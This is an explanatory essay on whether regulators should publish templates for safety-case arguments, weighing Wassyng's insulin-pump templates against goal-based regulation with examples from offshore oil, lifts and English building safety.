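# Should regulators publish fill-in templates for AI safety arguments?

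## Safety arguments and the kinds of template a regulator could publish

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear sites, offshore platforms, gas networks and railway signalling write them, often because a regulator requires one before the system can run. The practice is more than fifty years old in the United Kingdom, and researchers are now adapting it to AI.

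A regulator that wants a safety case must also decide how much of it to write. It can state what the company must show and leave the argument to the company, or it can publish a template. Templates range from a page of boxes for facts to a nearly finished argument with gaps for the product's name and test results. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues for reusable templates in AI on the ground that writing each safety case from scratch does not scale, because models change too quickly and teams often have no experience of safety cases. Engineers in older industries have not agreed on one form. According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the UK's professional network for safety-critical systems, no structure, format or notation has universal agreement, though standards in particular sectors may impose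 one for consistency.

### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a manufacturer has to show that the door of a new lift will not crush a passenger. The manufacturer starts with a claim, which is a statement that is either true or false. Here the claim is that the closing door cannot press on a passenger hard enough to injure them. Evidence is the tests, analyses or records that support the claim, such as measurements of the closing force and trials of the sensor that watches the doorway. The argument is the reason the evidence is enough to accept the claim. In this case, it might be that the sensor reverses the door when someone is in the way, and if the sensor misses them, a limiter on the motor keeps the force harmless, so an injury would take two separate failures at once. A full safety case repeats this structure at several levels. A claim about the whole lift rests on claims about the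 door, the brakes and the ropes, and the lowest-level claims rest directly on evidence.

In practice the argument is the part most likely to be missing. In *New Standards for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wassyng, Joannou and colleagues report that the industrial examples they had seen split claims into smaller claims and attached evidence, but never explained why the smaller claims were enough to support the larger ones. They use the term "assurance cases", which covers arguments about security and reliability as well as safety. They could not print extracts because the examples were confidential, so their report is an informed impression rather than a survey.

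An assumption is a statement the developer takes as true without support, such as that the building's owner will keep the door sensor clean. If it is false, any part of the argument that depends on it fails. Under ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a UK Ministry of Defence procedure for the equipment it buys, people with direct knowledge of the subject should review and agree any assumption that cannot be replaced with evidence. They should do this early, before the finished document reaches its reviewers.

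A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it. Some defeaters rebut the claim outright, such as an accident report showing that the lift door has already injured someone. Others undercut the reasoning. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which sets the rules for one way of drawing safety cases, gives the example of a driver travelling at 80 mph who seems to be breaking the speed limit until someone adds that the road is private. For the lift, an undercutting defeater might be that the engineers tested the sensor with a block at chest height, but a crawling child's hand would pass below the lowest beam. A defeater can also undermine the evidence itself, for instance if the force gauge was out of calibration.

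The developer may be able to answer a defeater, for example by pointing out that a gate keeps crawling children away from the lift. Reviewers can always find more defeaters, because an argument from tests to future behaviour always goes beyond what the tests covered, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises them to use some judgement about when to stop. Under ASEMS, project teams are expected to keep trying to refute the safety case for as long as the equipment is in service. Serious evidence against the case can mean withdrawing the equipment.

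An argument's structure is hard to see in long prose with many cross-references, so authors often draw it as a diagram. Two notations are common. Claims Arguments Evidence, from the firm Adelard, builds its diagrams from the three parts in its name. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, puts claims, which it calls goals, in rectangles, references to evidence in circles, and assumptions in ovals. A parallelogram holds the strategy for breaking a claim into smaller ones, and arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats GSN and the claim tree as similar techniques with the same purpose. A notation fixes the shapes but leaves their contents to the author, so it is not a template. The GSN standard is explicit that drawing an argument does not make it true.

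The safety case is also distinct from the report that summarises it at a given moment. The case can run from a few pages for low-risk equipment to the large body of material that supports a nuclear licence, and it may be spread across test records, design reviews and hazard logs. Under ASEMS, officials can approve the report but not the underlying evidence. A regulator that publishes a template for the report therefore controls what its reviewers read but leaves the developer free to organise the case differently.

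### Four kinds of template

Engineers use the word "template" loosely. The Ministry of Defence applies it to a list of headings. In GSN, a "template argument" is a repetitive part of an argument that an author draws once and fills in from a table, for example with a row for each hazard. The kinds of template are easier to tell apart by how much the regulator has written before the developer starts.

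A data form has fixed fields for facts and contains no argument. For the lift door it might look like this:

> Greatest closing force (newtons): ........  
> Doorway sensor, make and model: ........  
> Date of last sensor trial: ........  
> Test laboratory: ........

A manufacturer can fill in every line of the form truthfully without explaining why the door is safe. Any argument that it is safe has to come from the official who reads the form, who must know how much force injures a person and whether the trial was sound.

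With required headings, the regulator prescribes a table of contents and the developer supplies the reasoning. EN 50129, the European standard for railway signalling electronics, divides the safety case into six parts, from the definition of the system to the conclusion, and one of those, the technical safety report, into six sections of its own. The ASEMS headings include the assumptions, the limits on how operators may use the equipment, and any evidence found against the safety case. For the lift:

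> 5. Door  
> 5.1 Ways in which the door could injure a passenger  
> 5.2 How the design prevents each injury  
> 5.3 Tests and results  
> 5.4 Assumptions, and evidence against the conclusion

The manufacturer now has to reason, but the headings don't specify what counts as sound reasoning. Under 5.2, one company might describe its two safeguards and explain why they are independent, while another might write a sentence about warning signs.

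An argument pattern is a reusable fragment of argument with blanks, which the developer places inside a larger safety case. Denney and Pai (2015), in *Safety Case Patterns*, a NASA report, describe patterns as a way to capture reasoning that has already worked, and list what should accompany each one. The list includes the pattern's purpose, the circumstances in which it applies, and the work that remains after someone has used it. A good pattern also comes with a statement of when not to use it. In GSN a small triangle marks a blank, and other symbols mark branches that are optional or that call for a choice. A pattern for the door, in words:

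> Claim: the door of {lift} cannot injure a passenger by {way of being caught}.  
> Strategy: {first safeguard} prevents the injury, and {second safeguard} prevents it if the first fails.  
> This template is suitable where the two safeguards share no parts, but not where one power failure disables both.  
> Work remaining: evidence for each safeguard and for their independence.

Here the regulator has written some of the reasoning, but the developer still decides whether the pattern fits, where it belongs, and what evidence is good enough.

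An argument template is a whole argument written in advance, with blanks for the system and its evidence. Wassyng and colleagues, who want such templates to serve as standards, locate the difference from a pattern in completeness: the template covers every claim the safety case needs, so a template for lifts would run through ropes, brakes and emergency power as well as doors. By that test the "templates" of *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* are nearer to argument patterns, since a developer combines several of them to make one safety case. The part of the lift template that deals with the door might read:

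> Claim 3: the closing door of {lift} cannot crush a passenger.  
> Reasoning: claim 3.1 covers normal operation, claim 3.2 covers a failed sensor, and claim 3.3 rules out a single fault that disables both safeguards.  
> Claim 3.1: the {light curtain / pressure edge / both} reverses the door before it presses hard on anyone.  
> Evidence required: trials on the door as installed.  
> Acceptance criteria: an outside laboratory runs 500 trials, including some with an object the size of a toddler's hand at floor level, and the door reverses in all of them. The developer explains why the trials represent the building's passengers.  
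> Claim 3.2: with the sensor switched off, the closing force stays below 90 newtons.  
> Evidence required: ...

Acceptance criteria are the conditions that a piece of evidence must meet before it counts as supporting its claim. The template lists them in place of the evidence itself, which does not exist when the regulator writes the template. The choice of sensor in claim 3.1 is a branch. Wassyng and colleagues found they needed the same kind of branch for insulin pumps, because some pumps use a standard connector for the tubing and others do not, and the risks differ. The toddler's hand is a defeater that somebody thought of in advance and turned into a test. The developer has to notice any defeater missing from the template unaided.

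A regulator can also publish review criteria instead of a template. These set out what its assessors will look for but leave the form of the submission open. The UK's nuclear regulator has such a guide for its inspectors. The Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator, has a manual for judging gas companies' safety cases, which the companies can also use to see the standards they will face. For the lift, one criterion might be whether the trials included the smallest and lowest object likely to be in the doorway. This would cover much of what the acceptance criteria for claim 3.1 cover, without the argument around them.

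The other option is to publish a finished safety case for a real or imaginary system as an example. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group lists an "exemplar" gas safety case from the Ministry of Defence and a medical devices guide with a detailed hypothetical case. Neither was written by the regulator. The ministry wrote its case as a company that pipes gas would, and an industry association wrote the medical guide. An example gives a newcomer more guidance than a list of headings, but it doesn't show which of its features a safety case for a different product should share.

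Comparability is how well a reader can compare two developers' submissions and see where they differ in substance. Checkbox compliance is completing what a rule or form asks for without doing the thinking its author hoped to prompt. When the regulator writes more of a submission in advance, readers can compare submissions more easily, but developers can complete them with less thought.

### Mandatory, default or optional

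A template's legal force depends on whether it is mandatory, the default, or optional. If it is mandatory, the regulator rejects submissions in any other form. If it is the default, a developer may depart from it but must give reasons. Wassyng and colleagues intend their argument templates to be defaults. A developer whose product does not fit would alter the template, mark each changed or added element in the diagram, and document the departure as engineers already do when they deviate from a standard. If the template is optional, a developer may ignore it without explanation. For example, NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, accepts a safety case with either its own pro-forma cover sheet or an ordinary covering letter.

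Documents do not always fit neatly into one of these categories. Under ASEMS, project teams are expected to tailor the headings to each project and are not asked for reasons at that point in the procedure, so the headings fall somewhere between default and optional. A standard that looks voluntary can become mandatory in effect if a regulator makes compliance a condition of approval.

Whether regulators should publish templates is a separate question for each of the twelve combinations of four template kinds and three legal standings. A mandatory data form for lift doors would take a manufacturer an afternoon to fill in. A mandatory argument template could shut out a manufacturer whose lift doors are pushed open by hand, because claim 3.2 is about a door motor that the lift doesn't have. If the same template were a default, that manufacturer could depart from it by explaining why in writing.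 If it were optional, nobody would have to use it, but a small firm might well copy it anyway, because it would be the only argument the firm could be sure the regulator had read and found acceptable.

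## The case for publishing complete argument templates

Wassyng and colleagues want an argument template to be the standard for a class of products, replacing most of the standards manufacturers follow now. A company that makes insulin pumps would start from a complete safety argument for insulin pumps that manufacturers, academics and regulators had agreed on. It would fill in the argument while designing the pump, and the regulator would judge the pump against it.

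In *Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?* (2015), Wassyng, Singh and colleagues criticize existing software standards because most of them govern the development process. A company can hold every review and keep every record that such a standard requires and still produce a dangerous device. They say compliance gives at best a statistical guarantee about a class of devices, from which a reviewer can learn nothing about a particular one. They want standards to specify the evidence a company must produce about the product itself and the acceptance criteria for that evidence. Civil aviation's software standard, DO-178B, already does a little of this. It sets how thoroughly tests must exercise the decisions in a program, so a company can't comply just by having run some tests.

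A milder version of the proposal would keep standards in their conventional form and use the template only to guide the people drafting them. Wassyng and colleagues think this might be easier politically but less satisfying technically.

### Building a template from two insulin pumps

In the slides *A Template for an Assurance Case*, Wassyng (2015) explains the method step by step. Engineers write a safety case for one product, then adapt it for a similar product, changing only what they must. The second case adds some claims, removes others, and uses different evidence throughout. Whether a claim counts as added or removed depends only on which product came first. A template has to serve both products before either exists, so it treats added and removed claims the same way, as optional branches.

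The table applies the method to two imaginary insulin pumps, using features that Wassyng and colleagues take from real ones.

| Part of the safety case | Pump A | Pump B | In the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered dose matches the set dose | Claim | Same claim | Kept |
| Backlight | Claims about the light | No light, no claims | Optional branch: none or one |
| Connector for the tubing | Standard fitting | Maker's own fitting | Either-or branch: exactly one |
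| Glucose readings | Typed in | Typed in or sent by a meter | One-or-more branch |
| Dose measurements | Pump A's results | Pump B's results | Description of the evidence required, with acceptance criteria |

The backlight lets the user read the screen in the dark. It also uses battery power, so a pump with a backlight needs claims about power that other pumps do not. If the pump has no backlight, the developer deletes the whole branch.

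A connector joins every pump to the tubing that carries insulin into the body. The standard Luer connector is common throughout medicine, so it is easy to replace but may also accept tubing meant for something else. Other connectors carry different risks. The template therefore has a separate branch for each connector likely to be on the market, and the developer completes exactly one.

Glucose readings help determine the dose. A meter can send them to the pump or the user can type them in, and some pumps allow both. A link to a meter gives an attacker a way in that typing probably does not, while typing allows data entry errors. A pump that offers both routes needs both sets of claims, because the routes are there for convenience and neither is a backup for the other, so a safe meter link does not make up for a confusing keypad.

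These branches complicate the reasoning. In an ordinary safety case, a claim follows if all the smaller claims beneath it are true, but in a template it has to follow for every selection of branches the template allows. With two connectors listed, the three features above give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible pumps, and the argument must hold for all twelve. Features can also interact, as when a backlight and a radio link to a meter are each harmless alone but together drain the battery too fast. Wassyng and colleagues recommend keeping branches as independent as possible, but they admit that this is sometimes impossible and that engineers may not know when they have managed it.

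Two products are also too few to determine which kind of branch a template needs where products differ. Pumps A and B both accept typed readings, so a template based only on them would make typing compulsory and the meter optional. Only someone who knew of a pump that relies on its meter alone would write a one-or-more branch. The comparison shows how a template works, but writing a real one would require knowing most of the market.

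Wassyng and colleagues put product-specific details in the lower levels of the argument so that the upper levels can stay the same across products. The top claim is that the device does what it was designed to do, with tolerable risk, in its intended setting. In their 2016 chapter, four claims support it: the requirements are correct, the device as built meets them without introducing new dangers, maintenance and later changes will not make it less safe, and people will operate it within the stated assumptions. Many safety cases have one branch for each known hazard. Wassyng and colleagues object that no one can prove a list of hazards complete and that fixing one hazard often creates another. A device that doesn't meet its users' needs can also become dangerous when they work around the problem. Wassyng and colleagues had heard of radiation machines whose operators removed a protective cone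 because they could not otherwise treat very large patients.

The researchers say the four upper claims should not need to change from product to product. However, in the 2015 article the fourth claim was about safe behaviour when hardware fails, and a year later it was about operation within the assumptions. Researchers often revise their drafts, but if a regulator had published the 2015 version as a standard, every company using it would have had to rework the top of its safety case.

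### What regulators and developers would gain

Reviewers get better at finding flaws by reading many arguments of the same kind. If every company invents its own structure, reviewers have to work out how each argument is organised before looking for flaws, and finding a weakness in one case may not help them find the same weakness in the next. Wassyng, Maibaum and colleagues made this point in *Software Certification*, and it matters most for a body like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which evaluates thousands of medical device submissions a year. With a template, most submissions would present the same claims in the same order, so reviewers could go straight to the evidence and to the places where a company had changed the template.

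In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, John Rushby, a computer scientist who has written widely on assurance, gives a similar reason for caution about one-off safety cases. A standard gathers a community of people who know how to apply it, and he thinks their shared skill may support safety better than anything available to a company writing a case alone. He also thinks a custom case can fit its system better, cost less by leaving out unnecessary work, and allow more innovation. A template for a narrow class of products is meant to provide some of the benefits of each approach, and how well it does so depends on how similar the products are.

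Few engineers can write a valid safety argument. Wassyng's slides use Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes to illustrate the usual failing. The proof multiplies all the known primes together and adds one. Dividing the result by any known prime leaves a remainder of one, so the result must have a prime factor not on the list. Wassyng imagines someone replacing this proof with the line "Argue over the product of known primes + 1", which names the method but leaves out the reasoning. He thinks a safety case does the same when its only explanation is "Argue over mitigation of hazards". If few people can do better, it makes sense for them to write the argument once, as a template everyone can use.

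An error in a template would affect every product in the class, not just one company's. Under the proposal, it could also be corrected for everyone at once, because regulators would contribute what they learn from accident reports and every developer would use the latest approved version. That would help future products more than those already in use. The experts would also have to agree on what a good argument looks like, and Wassyng and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about this. Some think an argument can proceed claim by claim, while others think safety is a property of the whole system, so a series of local arguments will miss dangers that arise only when the parts work together. A committee could still choose one view and publish a template, which might be better than having no explicit reasoning, but it would be putting an unsettled theory into a standard.

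With a complete template, developers would know in advance what the regulator will accept, so they could plan their tests around the acceptance criteria and stop producing documents just in case someone asks for them. Different assessors would also be more likely to reach the same verdict on the same evidence. Wassyng and colleagues add that setting the criteria before anyone has built the product should reduce confirmation bias, since the company can't choose criteria to suit its results.

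Wassyng and colleagues come closest to a practical demonstration with buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it. Such errors in approved infusion pumps had killed patients, although commercial tools that examine code without running it can find them easily. The FDA came to recommend that manufacturers submit this analysis for all of a pump's software. Wassyng and colleagues recast the recommendation as a small part of a safety case. The claim is that the software is free of common errors of this type, the argument is that the analysis found no unresolved problems, and the evidence is its results. A manufacturer could strengthen the case by using a programming language that prevents many such errors. The example shows how a regulator can ask for specific evidence without dictating the design. But it covers only one claim, the FDA asked for the evidence through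 ordinary guidance, and Wassyng and colleagues report no figures on whether pumps became safer.

Small companies might gain the most from published templates. Large manufacturers can study their own earlier safety cases, but those are confidential, so a newcomer has almost nothing to learn from. A published template would give everyone a good example, although Wassyng and colleagues warn that it might be expensive to buy, as standards often are. They also note that many small firms think current standards are written for large organisations, partly because they require things like independent teams, which a small firm can't staff. A template's explicit directions would be easier to follow, but its technical requirements might be stricter and call for better-trained people, which a small company might not be able to afford.

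### Checkbox compliance, omissions and connected systems

Wassyng and colleagues accept that any template can lead to checkbox compliance. Their first remedy is to word the claims so that developers have to think. They replace the usual claim that all hazards have been mitigated with the claim that the implementation "has not added any unmitigated hazards". A developer can answer the usual claim by going through the hazards listed at the start of the project, whereas the revised one directs attention to hazards created by the design work, such as a backlight that shortens battery life.

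The revised wording is better, but a developer in a hurry can assert either sentence without doing any analysis. Wassyng and colleagues offer no trial comparing developers who use each version. Their stronger remedy is to require the developer to explain in writing why the evidence meets the acceptance criteria. A regulator can easily spot a missing explanation but has to read closely to notice a stock one copied from the last submission that passed. The requirement also brings back some of the free-form reasoning that the template was supposed to spare developers, though in smaller pieces. Explaining why forty trial users represent the people who will wear the pump is easier than designing the whole argument.

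A template may also omit something a developer needs. If a company invents a connector that the template does not cover, it would add its own branch and document the departure, so the reviewer would know where to look. If a developer wants to use a kind of evidence that the template does not mention, the template's explicit reasoning should show how the substitution affects the claims above it, regardless of whether whoever wrote the template overlooked that evidence or rejected it.

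*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal method for working out how far such a change spreads. The method applies to safety cases that cover a family of products, each with its own combination of features, and it determines which claims are still supported when the family changes. In one example, engineers modify an existing feature, B, and introduce a new one, C. The existing case still supports the main safety claim for products with neither feature, while products with B but not C need another check. For any product with C, the case doesn't support that claim until someone extends the argument to cover C, even if C looks minor. A similar rule is sensible for documented departures, where the company should treat every claim that depends on the new part as unproven until it has argued for it again. The method also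 gives a reason to use templates, because it can trace the effects of a change only through steps that engineers built from formal templates. When it reaches a step written by hand, it marks that step and everything beneath it for rechecking.

Documented departures work when the developer knows that the product is different. They don't help with a danger that neither the developer nor the template's writers have noticed, because a pump can have that danger and still satisfy every claim in the template. Wassyng and colleagues say that a way to recognise such gaps in a template still has to be developed. Departures also require the skill that the template was meant to supply, because a company with an unusual pump can't rely on the experts' argument for the unusual parts. It has to write its own reasoning for them, even though nobody has much experience with them.

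Wassyng and colleagues also suspect that existing standards contain useful requirements with no obvious place in a safety case. They do not yet know which ones, and until they do, a template might need other standards alongside it.

Wassyng and colleagues say that the current idea of a template will not adequately handle what they call open systems, which engineers assemble from other complete systems. An insulin pump, for example, might take its readings from another company's sensor and its settings from a phone app, each of which changes on its own schedule. Wassyng and colleagues add that no existing method handles such systems adequately either, so this counts against templates only if some other form of safety case would do better. It still limits where a regulator could use templates, and it is awkward for a proposal that they hoped would help with increasingly complex and connected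 products.

### Whether one argument fits a whole class of products

The proposal assumes that some classes of products are similar enough to share one structure of claims and arguments, with only a manageable number of differences. Wassyng and colleagues call this a major assumption and say they have no proof of it. In 2016 they had preliminary results for infusion pumps and some early ideas about cars. They also had no rule for how wide a class should be. They imagine an insulin pump sharing a template with a pump for painkillers, and a car sharing one with a minivan. A wider class gives reviewers more cases to learn from but adds branches to the template, and a template with enough branches would be as hard to review as a collection of unrelated safety cases. Differences in how companies work also add branches, because software written in the traditional way and software generated from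 models may need different arguments even when the finished products do the same job.

A later doctoral thesis from the same university, Chowdhury's *Assurance Case Templates* (2021), which Wassyng supervised, instead derives templates from existing standards. It sets out ten principles for doing so and applies them to ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics. A company that completes the template has done most of the work of showing that it complies with the standard, provided that whoever wrote the template foresaw how the company's product would vary. Chowdhury used an extended version of the template to look for weaknesses in over-the-air software updates for cars. The templates in the thesis are partial, however. Wassyng and colleagues proposed templates because standards concentrate on process, and a template derived from such a standard may do the same.

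*PLACIDUS* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to cover many products with one argument. Murphy and colleagues took a general model of an infusion pump from an earlier research project and marked six features as optional, which gave 36 valid combinations. Comparing finished safety cases, as in the two-pump method, becomes impractical for large families because each new feature can double the number of possible products. They therefore wrote one argument for the whole family. Its main claim was that after an alarm, the pump gives no dose until someone clears the alarm. Software searched the model for every alarm and gave each one its own branch of the argument, labelled with the feature that introduces the alarm. For example, the alarm for an excessive dose rate appears only in pumps that monitor the rate. A second program checked that alarm in all the pumps that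 have it and found no violation.

This shows that one argument can cover dozens of variants without a separate safety case for each. Murphy and colleagues say that the case is narrow and that they designed it to demonstrate their method. It deals with one safety property, and some of the evidence was still missing. All 36 pumps also came from a single model, so they were bound to have a great deal in common, while pumps from competing manufacturers might not. To find out, someone would have to fit real safety cases from several companies to one template and count the changes each case needed. Outside researchers can rarely do this because the cases are confidential, but a regulator that has already received them could try it before publishing a template.

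## The case for leaving the argument to the developer

Under goal-based regulation, the rules state the outcome a company has to show and leave the company to choose the means and write the argument. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, for example, requires employers to keep people safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", and each employer has to work out what that involves in its own workplace. A regulator can demand a safety case under such a law, and reject a bad one, without publishing any of the argument. Supporters of this approach think that working out the argument is the part of the work that makes people safer, and that even a good template does too much of it for the company.

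### Piper Alpha and the ownership argument

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that detailed rules alone could not control such risks, and offshore operators have had to submit safety cases since the early 1990s. Peter Wilkinson, who spent ten years at the British regulator and helped to develop this regime, defends it in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* against a critical paper of the same name.

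Wilkinson argues that rule-writers could never have kept up with offshore technology, and that relying on rules would have held back innovation, including new safety measures. The installations also differed too much for detailed rules. They included floating drilling rigs, steel platforms and vessels that process and store oil, and many companies ran them. Even platforms that looked alike usually had their own design and equipment. Wilkinson contrasts them with American nuclear submarines, which can follow detailed rules because they come in a few classes under one organisation. By the same reasoning, a template might suit any class of products as uniform as the submarines, and Wassyng and colleagues are relying on insulin pumps being such a class.

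Cullen's inquiry recommended using both goal-based regulation and prescriptive rules, and the offshore regulations still list subjects that every safety case must cover. Wilkinson counts the regime as goal-based because the company decides what to argue and the regulator then tests the argument.

The ownership argument is partly that the company running a platform knows its pipes, its crew and its near misses better than any official does, so it is best placed to work out what could go wrong. The argument is also about responsibility. A company given detailed rules can claim to be safe because it follows them, but a company that has to make a safety case must convince the regulator. The hosts of The Safety of Work, a podcast about safety research, describe this as shifting the burden of proof. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, a forum post, counts the same shift among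 the attractions of safety cases for AI.

A template would shift part of the burden back to the regulator. Suppose a lift door closes on a dog's lead, the lift moves off, and the lead injures the owner's hand. If the template had no claim about leads, the manufacturer can point out that it supported every claim the regulator asked for, and the regulator has to investigate a gap in an argument it wrote. A regulator that had accepted a free-form safety case would also share some of the blame, because its reviewers approved the argument, but it could still ask why the manufacturer had never thought of leads.

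Some evidence suggests that companies learn about their own risks by writing a safety case. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the offshore regulations improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest in *Safety Cases* that safety cases may work by prompting engineers to understand their system better, in which case automating the work would lose this benefit. A template might lose some of it too. However, Vectra reviewed literature on perceived benefits, which can't show how much a company would lose by starting from a template. Habli and colleagues also think the evidence for the value of safety cases in general is poor.

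Ownership also depends on the company writing the argument itself, and a regulator does not ensure this by declining to publish a template. Haddon-Cave, the judge who reviewed the loss of a British military aircraft, recalls in the speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) a railway inspector telling the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that using consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective".

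### Confirmation bias

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the paper Wilkinson was answering, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She objects that arguing for safety invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this first among the problems Leveson identified. An engineer asked to show that a lift door is safe will tend to plan trials the door is likely to pass, while one asked to find out how the door could hurt someone might spend an afternoon watching children play in the lobby.

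Confirmation bias may affect regulators too. In *NYTimes* (2014), a mailing-list discussion named after a newspaper article, the safety researcher Andrew Rae reports Leveson's suggestion that regulators come to share the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they ought to be opposing it. Peter Ladkin, another member of the list, asked in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft don't suffer badly from the same bias. The question is fair, because those engineers also judge evidence that a manufacturer has chosen, but Ladkin offers no evidence that they avoid the bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic, saying researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult and may be impossible.

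A template could make the bias worse, because it contains the conclusion before the product exists. Every blank beneath the sentence "the closing door of {lift} cannot crush a passenger" is for supporting evidence, so an engineer who has found a worrying result has no obvious place to put it. The regulator's reviewers may also find it harder to doubt reasoning that their own organisation has endorsed.

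Wassyng and colleagues reply that a template sets the acceptance criteria in advance. *Measurement + Control*, a message to the same mailing list, defends safety cases in general on similar grounds. Its author thinks that stating the reasons for believing a system is safe helps combat the bias in any demonstration of safety, and advises planning that demonstration early. The author also admits that people often apply the approach in retrospect, and that this supports Leveson's position. Habli and colleagues deny that companies always write safety cases at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible criticism.

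The reply is right about one kind of bias, because a template makes it harder for a developer to move the pass mark. If a template requires the door to reverse in all 500 trials, a manufacturer whose door reversed in 497 has failed. In a free-form argument, the same manufacturer could argue that the three failures involved an unusually thin object and that 99.4% is an excellent result.

The reply doesn't address the problem that developers may not look for dangers the template leaves out. Passing every check may convince the engineers that nothing is left to find. A template could include a section for evidence against the conclusion, as the Ministry of Defence's headings do, and that would help if the developer seriously searched for such evidence.

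What remains of Leveson's worry about bias also applies to developers' own arguments, so it only weakly supports goal-based regulation unless someone outside the company examines those arguments. Wilkinson accepts that the bias is important and says it is why the British and Australian offshore regimes rely so heavily on rigorous challenge from the regulator.

Leveson also wrote that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that the paper gives no source for this. But Wilkinson's British figures begin in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore regime did, so they can't show whether safety cases made the North Sea safer either. Major accidents are also rare, which makes it hard to separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of everything else that changed.

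### Routine safety cases and reassuring paperwork

In a 2008 article, *Are Safety Cases Working?*, Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, described seven traps, which Haddon-Cave summarises. The trap most relevant to templates is the "prescriptive" safety case, whose author has come to treat the work as routine and supplies a lot of detail that looks convincing but never amounts to an argument. In a related trap, which Kelly considered the biggest, producing a document becomes the company's aim. Other authors make excuses for a flawed design because changing it would cost too much, or claim, not quite accurately, that they have dealt with every known hazard. Some companies file the safety case away and never look at it again. Some have people who can write a safety case but nobody who can challenge it, and in others everyone becomes overconfident because of an elaborate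 diagram.

All of these traps can arise without a template from the regulator. An engineer can fall into a routine, for example, by copying the company's last successful safety case. A published template might spread the habit to companies that would otherwise have worked out their own arguments, but it would also let reviewers see which sentences came from the template and which the company wrote. That is hard to see when a company copies from its own files.

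Developers also tend to put their effort into satisfying the form. If the lift template requires trials with an object the size of a toddler's hand, the manufacturer will adjust the sensor until it detects that object every time. The regulator wanted this, but the engineers might have prevented more injuries by spending those weeks on dog leads. Habli and colleagues point out that the money for a safety case probably comes out of some other safety activity, and this applies even when the form is harmless. A company writing its own argument will also try to please the reviewer, but with less idea of how to do it. That may push the company to look more widely, or it may just lead it to write more.

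Supporters of goal-based regulation also expect hazards to go unreported if the form has no box for them. Someone filling it in may assume that the boxes cover everything important, or may notice another hazard but see nothing to gain by raising it. The council of British fire chiefs, NFCC (2023), had a similar worry when the government was planning safety cases for high-rise flats. An older fire safety law protects "relevant persons", a category that leaves out firefighters responding to an emergency. The chiefs feared that building managers would use the same category in their safety cases and forget about firefighters. Managers could make this mistake without a template, and clear wording from the regulator could prevent it.

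A finished document can also make its readers more confident without giving them any information about the risk. Alexander and Rae call this probative blindness. Rae and David Provan draw a related distinction between safety work, which is what an organisation does in the name of safety, and the safety of work, which is whether the people doing the job are protected from harm. An organisation can do more safety work without making those people any safer. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes an extreme case, "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe. A template could add to the problem because it supplies so much of the reassuring text in advance. But a company can also produce reassuring paperwork without a template, as the Nimrod aircraft's safety case showed.

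### Britain's Building Safety Regulator

After the Grenfell Tower fire in London, the British government created a Building Safety Regulator for England. The person or organisation responsible for a block of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high must now prepare a safety case report on the risks of structural failure and the spread of fire. The regulator publishes guidance but no template for the argument.

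The Health and Safety Executive set out the principles in September 2021, while the legislation was still in Parliament. Hywel Davies writes in *Making a case* that the Executive stressed above all that those responsible should think critically about each building, and should not use a template or reuse an earlier report of their own. Two blocks of the same height can have different cladding, escape routes and residents, so a report that is sound for one may be wrong for the other.

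Many building owners wanted more help. The research firm Kantar Public interviewed 24 private housing organisations and universities for the Health and Safety Executive's *Safety case and safety case guidance research* (2023). They generally found the guidance clear, but most did not know what a safety case report would look like, and many were waiting to hear more from the regulator before doing anything else. People in technical jobs asked for more detail. Resident management companies, through which residents run their own building, tended to find the existing guidance overwhelming.

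The Building Safety Regulator's *Safety case toolkit*, published in February 2024, gives worked examples of common problems in older buildings and suggests ways to think about them. One example is a rubbish chute that opens directly onto a corridor, where a fire in the bin store could send smoke into every floor. The owner could enclose the chute behind self-closing doors, fit a shutter at the bottom, or install sprinklers over the bins. Sealing the chute would also stop the smoke, but residents might then leave rubbish bags in the corridor, which is another fire hazard. The owner may also decide that the building already has every reasonable protection, but must then record why.

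In another example, an owner had fitted card-operated locks to more than 200 fire doors and could not show that the doors still resisted fire. The owner had one door tested, and it passed, which saved the cost of replacing the rest. One door is a small sample, and whether it represents the others depends on how alike they are. The owner is well placed to find that out. A template that required a certificate for every door might have forced the owner to replace them all.

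Owners remained confused about what they needed. In April 2024 the building safety minister and the regulator's director wrote to the industry about "unacceptably high charges" for work on safety case reports (Rowley and White, 2024). They said that some people wrongly believed every part of a safety case needed new investigations, when owners could often use existing ones. They asked suppliers to lay out quotations consistently so that residents could compare them, but did not ask for the same consistency in the safety case reports.

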